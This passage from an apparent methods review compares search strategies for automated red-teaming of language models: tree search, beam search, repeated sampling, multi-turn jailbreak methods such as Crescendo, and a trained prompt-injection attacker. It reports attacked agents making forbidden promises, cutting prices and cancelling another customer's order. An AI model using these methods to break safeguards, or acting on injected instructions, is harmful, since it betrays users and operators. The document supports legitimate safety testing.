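where N is the number of strategies so far. It falls to 0.24 after six strategies and reaches its floor of 0.1 at the twelfth.

In the shop's search, a strategy based on late gifts might succeed 60% of the time but would get only two refinements, even if it remained the best. The limit keeps one early success from using up the budget, but it cuts off a strategy that needs a third refinement to work. A strategy near the threshold may also get its refinements by luck, because the standard error over 50 questions is 6.5 points if its true success rate is 30%.

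Li and colleagues tested TreeTeaming on twelve models, some of them now old, and report that it had the highest success rate on eleven. It succeeded 87.6% of the time on GPT-4o, where a fixed method reached 97.8%, and 61.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the fixed methods got five runs per test case, while TreeTeaming could use up to 15 strategies with five refinement attempts per test case. If success with any strategy counts, as seems likely, TreeTeaming had many more chances on each test case.

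The ablations mostly test other parts of the system. Replacing the tree with a flat list of strategies lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 87.6% to 71.8%, and on two other models by 1.6 and 4.2 points. The flat list's strategies were also less varied, even though both versions had the same limits on strategies and attempts, so the categories seem to have helped by producing more varied ideas. Changing the starting threshold made a difference of only a few points, and the best value depended on the model. None of the ablations varied the limit of two refinements, so it's unclear whether that limit was a good choice.

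On Qwen3-VL-235B, using a stronger model as the proposer, which builds test cases, raised the success rate by 13.4 points, compared with 4.2 points for a stronger planner, which chooses and writes strategies.

TreeTeaming also has a checker that rejects test cases that don't follow their strategy. In a sample of 200, it wrongly rejected only 3 of the 173 cases that followed their strategy but let through 15 of the 27 that didn't. With the checker, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 78.8% to 87.6%. Some of that gain may come from leaving the rejected cases out of the calculation. They succeeded only 14.6% of the time, and if they made up 12% of the total, excluding them would account for the entire increase.

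### Starting from an earlier tree

A full TreeTeaming search took 11.75 hours on average. Reusing the strategies from an earlier target model cut this by 42%, to 6.82 hours. Strategies found on DeepSeek-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had success rates of 81.6% and 82.8% on GPT-4o, not far below the 87.6% from a fresh search. The finished test cases from the same two models worked only 18.8% and 29.4% of the time. Reusing the strategies to write new test cases for each target model is therefore better than reusing the test cases themselves.

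Wang and colleagues found that finished prompts transferred even worse. Prompts from their search on o3-mini worked on 3% of the AgentDojo search tasks when the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the older handwritten prompts worked on 12%. By contrast, *RedTWIZ* reports that strategies from a tree built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much higher success rates on Llama models.

An old tree also directs the search away from subjects where the earlier model did well. If an update to the shop's assistant fixes the fault with gifts but creates one with store credit, the old tree will still send most calls to gifts. The shop should reserve part of its budget for new openings.

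### Running several trials at once

Running trials in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of calls. It also interferes with selection, because the search has to choose new test cases before it has the results of those still running. *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) points out that two workers using the same statistics will choose the same node.

In the example with 20 visits and an exploration constant of 1, the scores were 0.85 for A, 0.71 for B and 1.22 for C. Five workers choosing at the same time would all choose C. If each unfinished trial counts as a visit and the averages stay the same, the first three workers go to C and the other two to A.

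A common alternative, *virtual loss*, temporarily counts each unfinished trial as a loss. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) traces the technique to a 2008 paper but does not identify its inventor. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* instead gives an unfinished trial the branch's average reward, which makes the temporary statistics more realistic. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) makes the loss proportional to the branch's average to handle scores with no known limits. This would be useless in a search for rare failures, because most averages are 0 and the loss would be 0 too.

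These corrections spread the workers out, but they can't supply the missing results. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) warns that parallel search can perform much worse than sequential search for this reason. If the shop runs 50 trials at once, a 500-trial search can respond to its results only nine times. Running ten separate trees, each one trial at a time, avoids outdated statistics but has the same drawbacks as restarting the search ten times.

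## Does tree search beat simpler methods at the same cost?

No published test seems to settle this. A decisive test would have to run MCTS, repeated sampling, greedy refinement (always improving the best prompt so far) and beam search with the same proposer, judge and number of tokens, then count the failures each finds in a language model. GPTFuzzer's ablation gave each selection rule the same number of queries, but MCTS-Explore's lead over UCB was within sampling error, and the ablation didn't include independent sampling. LLaVAShield's MCTS could use about six times as many exchanges as the linear search it beat, and the methods compared with BRT had different proposers.

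The closest evidence comes from tests of beam search and of multi-turn conversations. These tests don't include MCTS, but they show how much of a method's success can come from its budget, judge or proposer.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the shop tests its chat assistant with MCTS and with repeated sampling, allowing each method 500 calls. MCTS finds 12 forbidden refund promises and sampling finds 7. This difference could still be very weak evidence that MCTS is the better method.

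MCTS may have had a better proposer or started from questions that had worked before, so both methods need the same proposer, instructions and starting questions. If MCTS shows the proposer earlier replies, the shop should also run a version of sampling that does this, because shared feedback can matter more than the tree, as it did in *VisInteract*. The same judge should score both sets of results at the end, and a person should check what it flags.

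Methods that make the same number of calls can use very different numbers of tokens. If each exchange adds 300 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, a 12-turn conversation takes 23,400 tokens, while twelve separate one-turn questions take 3,600. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limits its multi-turn methods to one conversation of at most five turns per test goal and sets its single-turn methods to make a roughly comparable number of target calls, but their token use could still differ greatly.

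The shop should also count distinct failures, because all 12 promises could come from one fault with gifts, while the 7 come from four different faults.

Finally, confirming a small lead takes many test goals. If two methods each succeed on about 80% of 100 goals, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points as statistically significant requires roughly 900 goals per method. Using the same goals for both methods reduces that number, since a hard goal is usually hard for both. Search results also vary by chance from run to run, so each goal needs several runs.

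In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. The methods below show how large the effect of these flaws can be.

### The budget and the judge can reverse the ranking

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five methods that use multi-turn conversations to get models to comply with requests they should refuse. They used 159 requests from HarmBench. Each method first ran with its original settings, its own judge and up to 50 exchanges with the target model. It then ran with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. In the strictest test, a success counted only if three different judges agreed. The results on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were:

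| Method | Original settings, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, which follows one fixed plan, moved from fourth place to first. Its 5-point gain from a smaller budget is probably due to chance or the changed settings. It also came first on two Llama models in the strictest test, but X-Teaming beat it on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%.

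Methods that try alternatives lost the most under the smaller budget. Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly, X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker can switch between lines of questioning. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo stayed at about 24%. MCTS also uses calls to try alternatives, so its advantage may depend on a large budget.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues then replaced parts of Crescendo one at a time with parts from the other methods. Replacing the way it writes prompts lowered the success rate a great deal, while replacing the rule that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop mattered less. That rule does much the same job as the selection step in tree search, so a tester with limited time should probably improve the prompt writing first.

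But the control rule did matter. Combining Crescendo's way of writing prompts with X-Teaming's refinement and control rules gave the highest success rate on 19 of 21 target models, and beat plain Crescendo by more than 20 points on several of them. X-Teaming's control rule, which follows the judge's scores, is simpler than MCTS.

### Can resampling match a conversation?

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success on 86% of its test goals with five-turn conversations and 35% with single prompts, but the conversations used up to five times as many target calls. As with LLaVAShield's linear search, the result of repeated single prompts depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty. Five single prompts per goal could succeed on anywhere from 35% of the goals, if the same ones failed every time, to 88%, if all were equally hard, so the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the conversation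 itself helped.

*MultiBreak* also found more failures with multi-turn conversations than with single prompts, using one attempt of each kind per goal. A six-turn conversation needs six replies from the target model, so it should be compared with six single prompts. Some failures may well occur only in conversations. For example, the shop's assistant might make a promise only after several sympathetic answers, so asking the final question on its own would never reveal the failure. A test that allows both methods the same number of replies would show how common such failures are.

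Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested resampling within multi-turn search. They ran Crescendo repeatedly with the same plan, relying on random sampling to vary the conversations, and compared it with X-Teaming's prompt writing, which used a different prepared strategy for each run. Both used the same refinement and control rules. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly. By the end, repeating one plan had worked about as well as varying the strategy.

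A different experiment favours learning from earlier replies. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had a language model at OpenAI write messages to try to make a target model break an instruction from its developer. They compared N independent attempts with N sequential ones, where the attacker saw each result before writing its next message. With the same number of calls to the target model, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest with many calls.

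This is good evidence against blind resampling, but the sequential version has no tree and is much simpler to build than MCTS, so MCTS would have to beat it as well. The comparison also counts calls to the target model, but an attacker that rereads its earlier attempts needs more tokens for each new one.

Tests on ordinary tasks don't show a clear advantage for MCTS either. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) gave MCTS and one-shot generation three tries each on 100 optimization problems. MCTS solved 82 and one-shot generation solved 78, a difference that could easily be chance. The two methods may have used different numbers of tokens, though. Full tree search averaged about 64,600 tokens, while a version that searched on some problems and reused the results on others got nearly the same best reward with 19,600.

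*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* compares methods with equal token budgets on hard maths problems. With Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest budget, repeated sampling seems to have produced about 1,530 answers, of which 37% were correct. A version of the MCTS by Misaki and colleagues produced about 1,020, of which 29% were correct, and repeated refinement did worse than both. The order was the same with two and three times as many tokens. However, these totals don't show how many different problems each method solved at least once. That number would matter more to a tester, because a second failure on the same goal adds little.

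### Value Probes: beam search with the same tokens

Jao and Lampinen provide the most careful comparison, although they test beam search instead of MCTS. Their baseline is Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model simulates the target model's user and environment. This auditor decides when to continue a conversation and when to go back and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript.

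In the beam search, the auditor only writes messages. At each turn, it writes two possible next messages for each of four conversations, the target model answers all eight, and the search keeps four of the eight resulting conversations. A 12-turn audit therefore uses 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies from the target model. The behaviours, model sizes and number of audits were the same as in Jao and Lampinen's comparison of means and maxima, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout.

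Jao and Lampinen counted each Petri audit only up to the point where it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They calculated this cut-off separately for the auditor's tokens and the target model's tokens and used the later one, which slightly favours Petri.

The outcome was again the highest judge score in an audit, averaged over the 18 behaviours (the Max Value Probe is the one trained on maxima):

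| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, language-model judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The 95% intervals for these averages extend 0.07 to 0.11 either way, mainly because results vary between behaviours, so comparing the methods on each behaviour gives a clearer result. Beam search with random survivors beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on each of the others, and the intervals for all three differences exclude zero. Ranking the conversations with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10.

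The random version therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain over Petri. It pursued several conversations at once without ranking them by how promising they were. This suggests that Petri's auditor is poor at choosing when to go back, or that following one conversation at a time is too narrow.

The comparison lacks a simple control of eight independent 12-turn conversations, which would also have used 96 replies but involved no tree or selection. If this control had also scored 0.72, the random version's gain would be due to having several conversations, and branching would have added nothing. If it had scored 0.57, the gain would be due to branching from the middle of conversations.

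### Does a peak score favour the wider search?

The highest score tends to rise with the number of replies scored, just as a noisy judge gives more high scores by luck when it scores more replies. The comparison would therefore favour beam search if its audits contained more scored replies than Petri's. Jao and Lampinen match the two methods on tokens, but they don't report how many replies the Petri audits contained.

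To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every reply deserves the same score. The highest of 96 scores would exceed the true value by about 0.25 on average, the highest of 24 by about 0.19, and the highest of 12 by about 0.16. Even if Petri had produced only 12 replies, the extra scores would explain a gap of only about 0.09, smaller than the table's gaps of 0.15 to 0.34. A noisier judge would make the effect larger, but scores within a branch probably share many of their errors, because the judge scores each conversation up to that point, and this would make the effect smaller.

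The comparison between random survivors, probe and judge doesn't have this problem because all three versions score 96 replies. But a peak score doesn't measure the number of distinct failures, so a search that finds one fault forty times gets the same score as one that finds forty faults. Narrow beams could easily produce this repetition, because all four surviving conversations may descend from a single opening message.

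### How the probe works and where it can be used

While a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. For each exchange, Jao and Lampinen average the activations of one layer over all the tokens, which gives a single list h. The probe multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

estimated value = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

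Each probe's weights are fitted by least squares to predict the discounted judge scores from earlier audits. The target model doesn't change. Each behaviour and model size has its own probe, and separate validation data determine which layer to use.

In a shop audit, the probe might give a high value to a sympathetic answer that contains no promise, because similar activations preceded promises in the training conversations. An ordinary judge scores what the assistant has already done. Jao and Lampinen's ranking judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also estimates what will happen next, but it needs three calls per candidate, or 288 calls on top of the 96 target replies. The table leaves these calls out because it matches methods only on the tokens used by the auditor and the target model. The probe performed about as well as this judge and adds almost no computation during an audit.

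Training the probe takes extra work because it requires a set of finished and scored audits. This is a particular problem for well-behaved models, whose audits contain few failures to learn from. Jao and Lampinen therefore took conversations from audits of the 4B model, ran the same text through a larger model, and trained a probe on the larger model's activations and the original scores. On the 12B and 27B models, these probes performed within about 0.01 of probes trained on the models' own conversations.

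Transferred probes also worked on Gemma 4 31B, a newer model. Beam search scored 0.79 with a transferred probe and 0.68 when survivors were chosen at random, and the probe did better on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A developer could therefore have a probe ready as soon as a new model is finished. It is unknown whether probes transfer between unrelated model families, since every target was a Gemma model.

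Probes require access to a model's activations, so they work only on openly available models or for companies testing their own models. The shop couldn't use a probe if it rented its assistant through a service that returns only text.

### What MCTS would add to beam search

Jao and Lampinen sketch an MCTS version but do not test it. The probe's estimate would set each new node's starting value and help decide which of the auditor's proposed messages to expand first. The judge's scores at the end of conversations would be the rewards. After the search, its visit statistics could be used to train a better probe, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches.

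They also describe *Monte Carlo beam search*, which ranks candidates by continuing each conversation to the end. One full continuation for each of the eight candidates at every turn would take 8 × (11 + 10 + … + 1) = 528 target replies, in addition to the original 96. The probe could replace most of these continuations, so that full ones are run only for candidates whose estimates are close.

With beam search, the number of calls is known in advance, and the eight replies of each turn can run at the same time, so an audit takes 12 rounds of waiting. MCTS with 96 single-reply iterations would need 96 rounds, unless it ran trials in parallel and chose them using outdated statistics. However, MCTS could use more of its calls on promising conversations and return to one it had left.

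Tree search can return to an earlier conversation, which helps when early scores are misleading. Beam search permanently drops any conversation that isn't among the best four, even if its next turn would have led to a promise. But 96 replies don't allow much returning, since an even split across eight openings gives each only 12.

Jao and Lampinen expect better search to help mainly with behaviours where all the methods still score far below the maximum. That seems right, because a peak score of nearly 1 leaves little room to improve.

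### Paying for the search in advance

Reinforcement learning can move much of the computation into training. A developer trains the proposer on many test goals, then uses it on new ones instead of searching from scratch each time.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker against several defending models at once. Most of the tests concern prompt injection. The attacker could change one limited part of what the defender read, such as a single search result, and earned a reward if the defender did what the attacker wanted. The defenders earned rewards for resisting and for completing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

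The attacker can still search when it is in use, by sending a draft to the defender, reading the response and revising the draft before submitting a final version. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human testers when it wrote a single attack without any trial runs. It did better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. In three runs of each model, GPT-Red also got further than GPT-5.5 with the same number of attacker tokens on a set of ten difficult tasks, although the two made similar progress on the easier ones.

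In a test resembling the shop example, an AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and could set prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

Training makes sense if the later savings exceed its cost. If training costs F, a fresh search costs s per test goal, and the trained attacker costs t, then the number of goals has to be greater than

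F / (s − t).

Suppose training costs as much as a million calls and reduces the search for each goal from 500 calls to 100. The savings equal the cost of training after 2,500 goals. The shop will never search for that many, but a company that tests every new model on thousands of goals may reach that number quickly.

A trained attacker can also settle on a narrow set of methods, as often happened when Wallace and colleagues trained against a single defender. Using many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the problem. They also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate against it in the competition scenarios was below 4%. This could mean that GPT-5.6 is generally robust, or that it has learned to recognize GPT-Red's habits. Its better results on attacks by humans somewhat support the first explanation, but a search with a different proposer would be a useful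 check.

The GPT-Red evaluation did not include a tree-search method for comparison. A proposer trained like GPT-Red could also be used inside a tree search, so testers need to compare GPT-Red inside a tree search against GPT-Red making the same number of sequential attempts.

### Adapting without a tree

A search can learn from its results by keeping a score for each category of test. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use 12 categories, including hallucination, excessive refusal and prompt injection. CART tries each category early on and then uses Thompson sampling to choose where to test next. For a category with n tests and f failures, the draw comes from the distribution

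Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

which is centred near the observed failure rate and becomes narrower with more tests.

Suppose the shop has found three bad promises in ten questions about gifts and none in two questions about store credit. If these are the only categories, store credit is still chosen in the next draw 33% of the time, because two clean answers are little evidence about it. A language model then writes the new question, with instructions to vary features such as the customer, the format or the language. CART also takes ideas from a collection of existing test cases at regular intervals.

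Zhang, Lv and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds per target model on each of two collections of text cases, and 3,200 rounds on cases for agents with tools. CART produced a higher failure rate than replaying the stored cases unchanged for every target model that had a baseline. The difference was largest for agents, where the stored cases caused almost no failures.

The baseline is weak because it neither writes new prompts nor learns from replies. The result shows that adapted prompts produce more failures than old ones, but it doesn't show whether Thompson sampling helped, because the same proposer might have done as well by taking the categories in turn. The failure rate also counts repeated failures of the same kind. In the agent tests, the category for registering malicious tools received the most tests and produced the most failures.

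In a second experiment, the failure rate depended mostly on the proposer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target model and tried all 49 combinations of seven proposers and seven judges. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, while replaying the stored cases gave at most 5.5%. Differences between proposers accounted for 73.9% of the variation and differences between judges for 5.6%. The rest came from particular combinations and chance. GPT-5.5 was the most successful proposer, with an average failure rate of 57.8%, compared with 12.7% to 25.8% for the other six.

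These averages combine very different failure rates. With GPT-5.5 as the proposer, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Each judge's feedback also guided its own run, so the two judges scored different conversations. A comparison of search methods that also changed the proposer or judge could make almost any method look best.

In *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther et al., 2026), a language model designed the testing systems. The most successful system created new prompts by combining and altering the best earlier ones.

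### When each method should win

An invented example shows why the structure of the failure matters. Suppose the assistant makes a forbidden promise only after giving a sympathetic answer. One opening question in ten gets a sympathetic answer, and one follow-up question in twenty then leads to a promise. The shop can make 200 target calls.

With independent two-turn conversations, the shop gets 100 tries with a 0.5% chance each, or a 39% chance of at least one promise. If it instead asks 20 opening questions and tries nine follow-ups to each answer, it still makes 200 calls, but the chance rises to 53% because reusing each opening leaves more calls for follow-ups. Branching can therefore help even without scores to guide it.

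If a judge can recognize a sympathetic answer, the shop can do much better. It asks 40 opening questions, which gives it a 98.5% chance of at least one sympathetic answer, and uses the other 160 calls to follow up on those answers. The overall chance of getting a promise is then about 98%. This is a simple beam search, and MCTS could hardly improve on it.

The advantage disappears if the judge gives the wrong answers high scores. For example, if it scores long answers highly and sympathetic answers are short, the beam search drops the conversations it should keep. Independent sampling would still have its 39% chance. MCTS could recover by returning to the low-scoring openings if it had enough calls left and a large enough exploration constant.

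For reasoning tasks, *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) predicts that deep search will work with light feedback when a model's answers vary little. When they vary a lot, independent samples already cover many possibilities, so deep search needs strong feedback at every step to do better. If the same holds for proposers, a tester whose proposer varies a lot should try independent sampling first and save tree search for cases where the judge's intermediate scores are reliable.

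For the shop and similar testers, the conditions come to this:

| Method | Should do best when |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One message is enough, and failures occur at least once in every few dozen tries |
| Sequential refinement | Replies show what to change, and one line of questions can lead to the failure |
| Beam search | Failures take several turns, and early scores usually point the right way |
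| MCTS | Early scores are informative on average but often wrong for single replies, and the budget allows many returns to the same branches |
| Trained attacker | The tester has thousands of similar goals and can pay for training |
| Sampling over categories | There are many kinds of failure and little evidence of where they are |

With 500 calls, the conditions that favor MCTS are the hardest to meet. It needs scores that are informative but noisy, and enough repeated visits to average out the noise. Beam search can use reliable scores with less effort, and if the scores contain no information, MCTS spreads its visits evenly and has little advantage over sampling.
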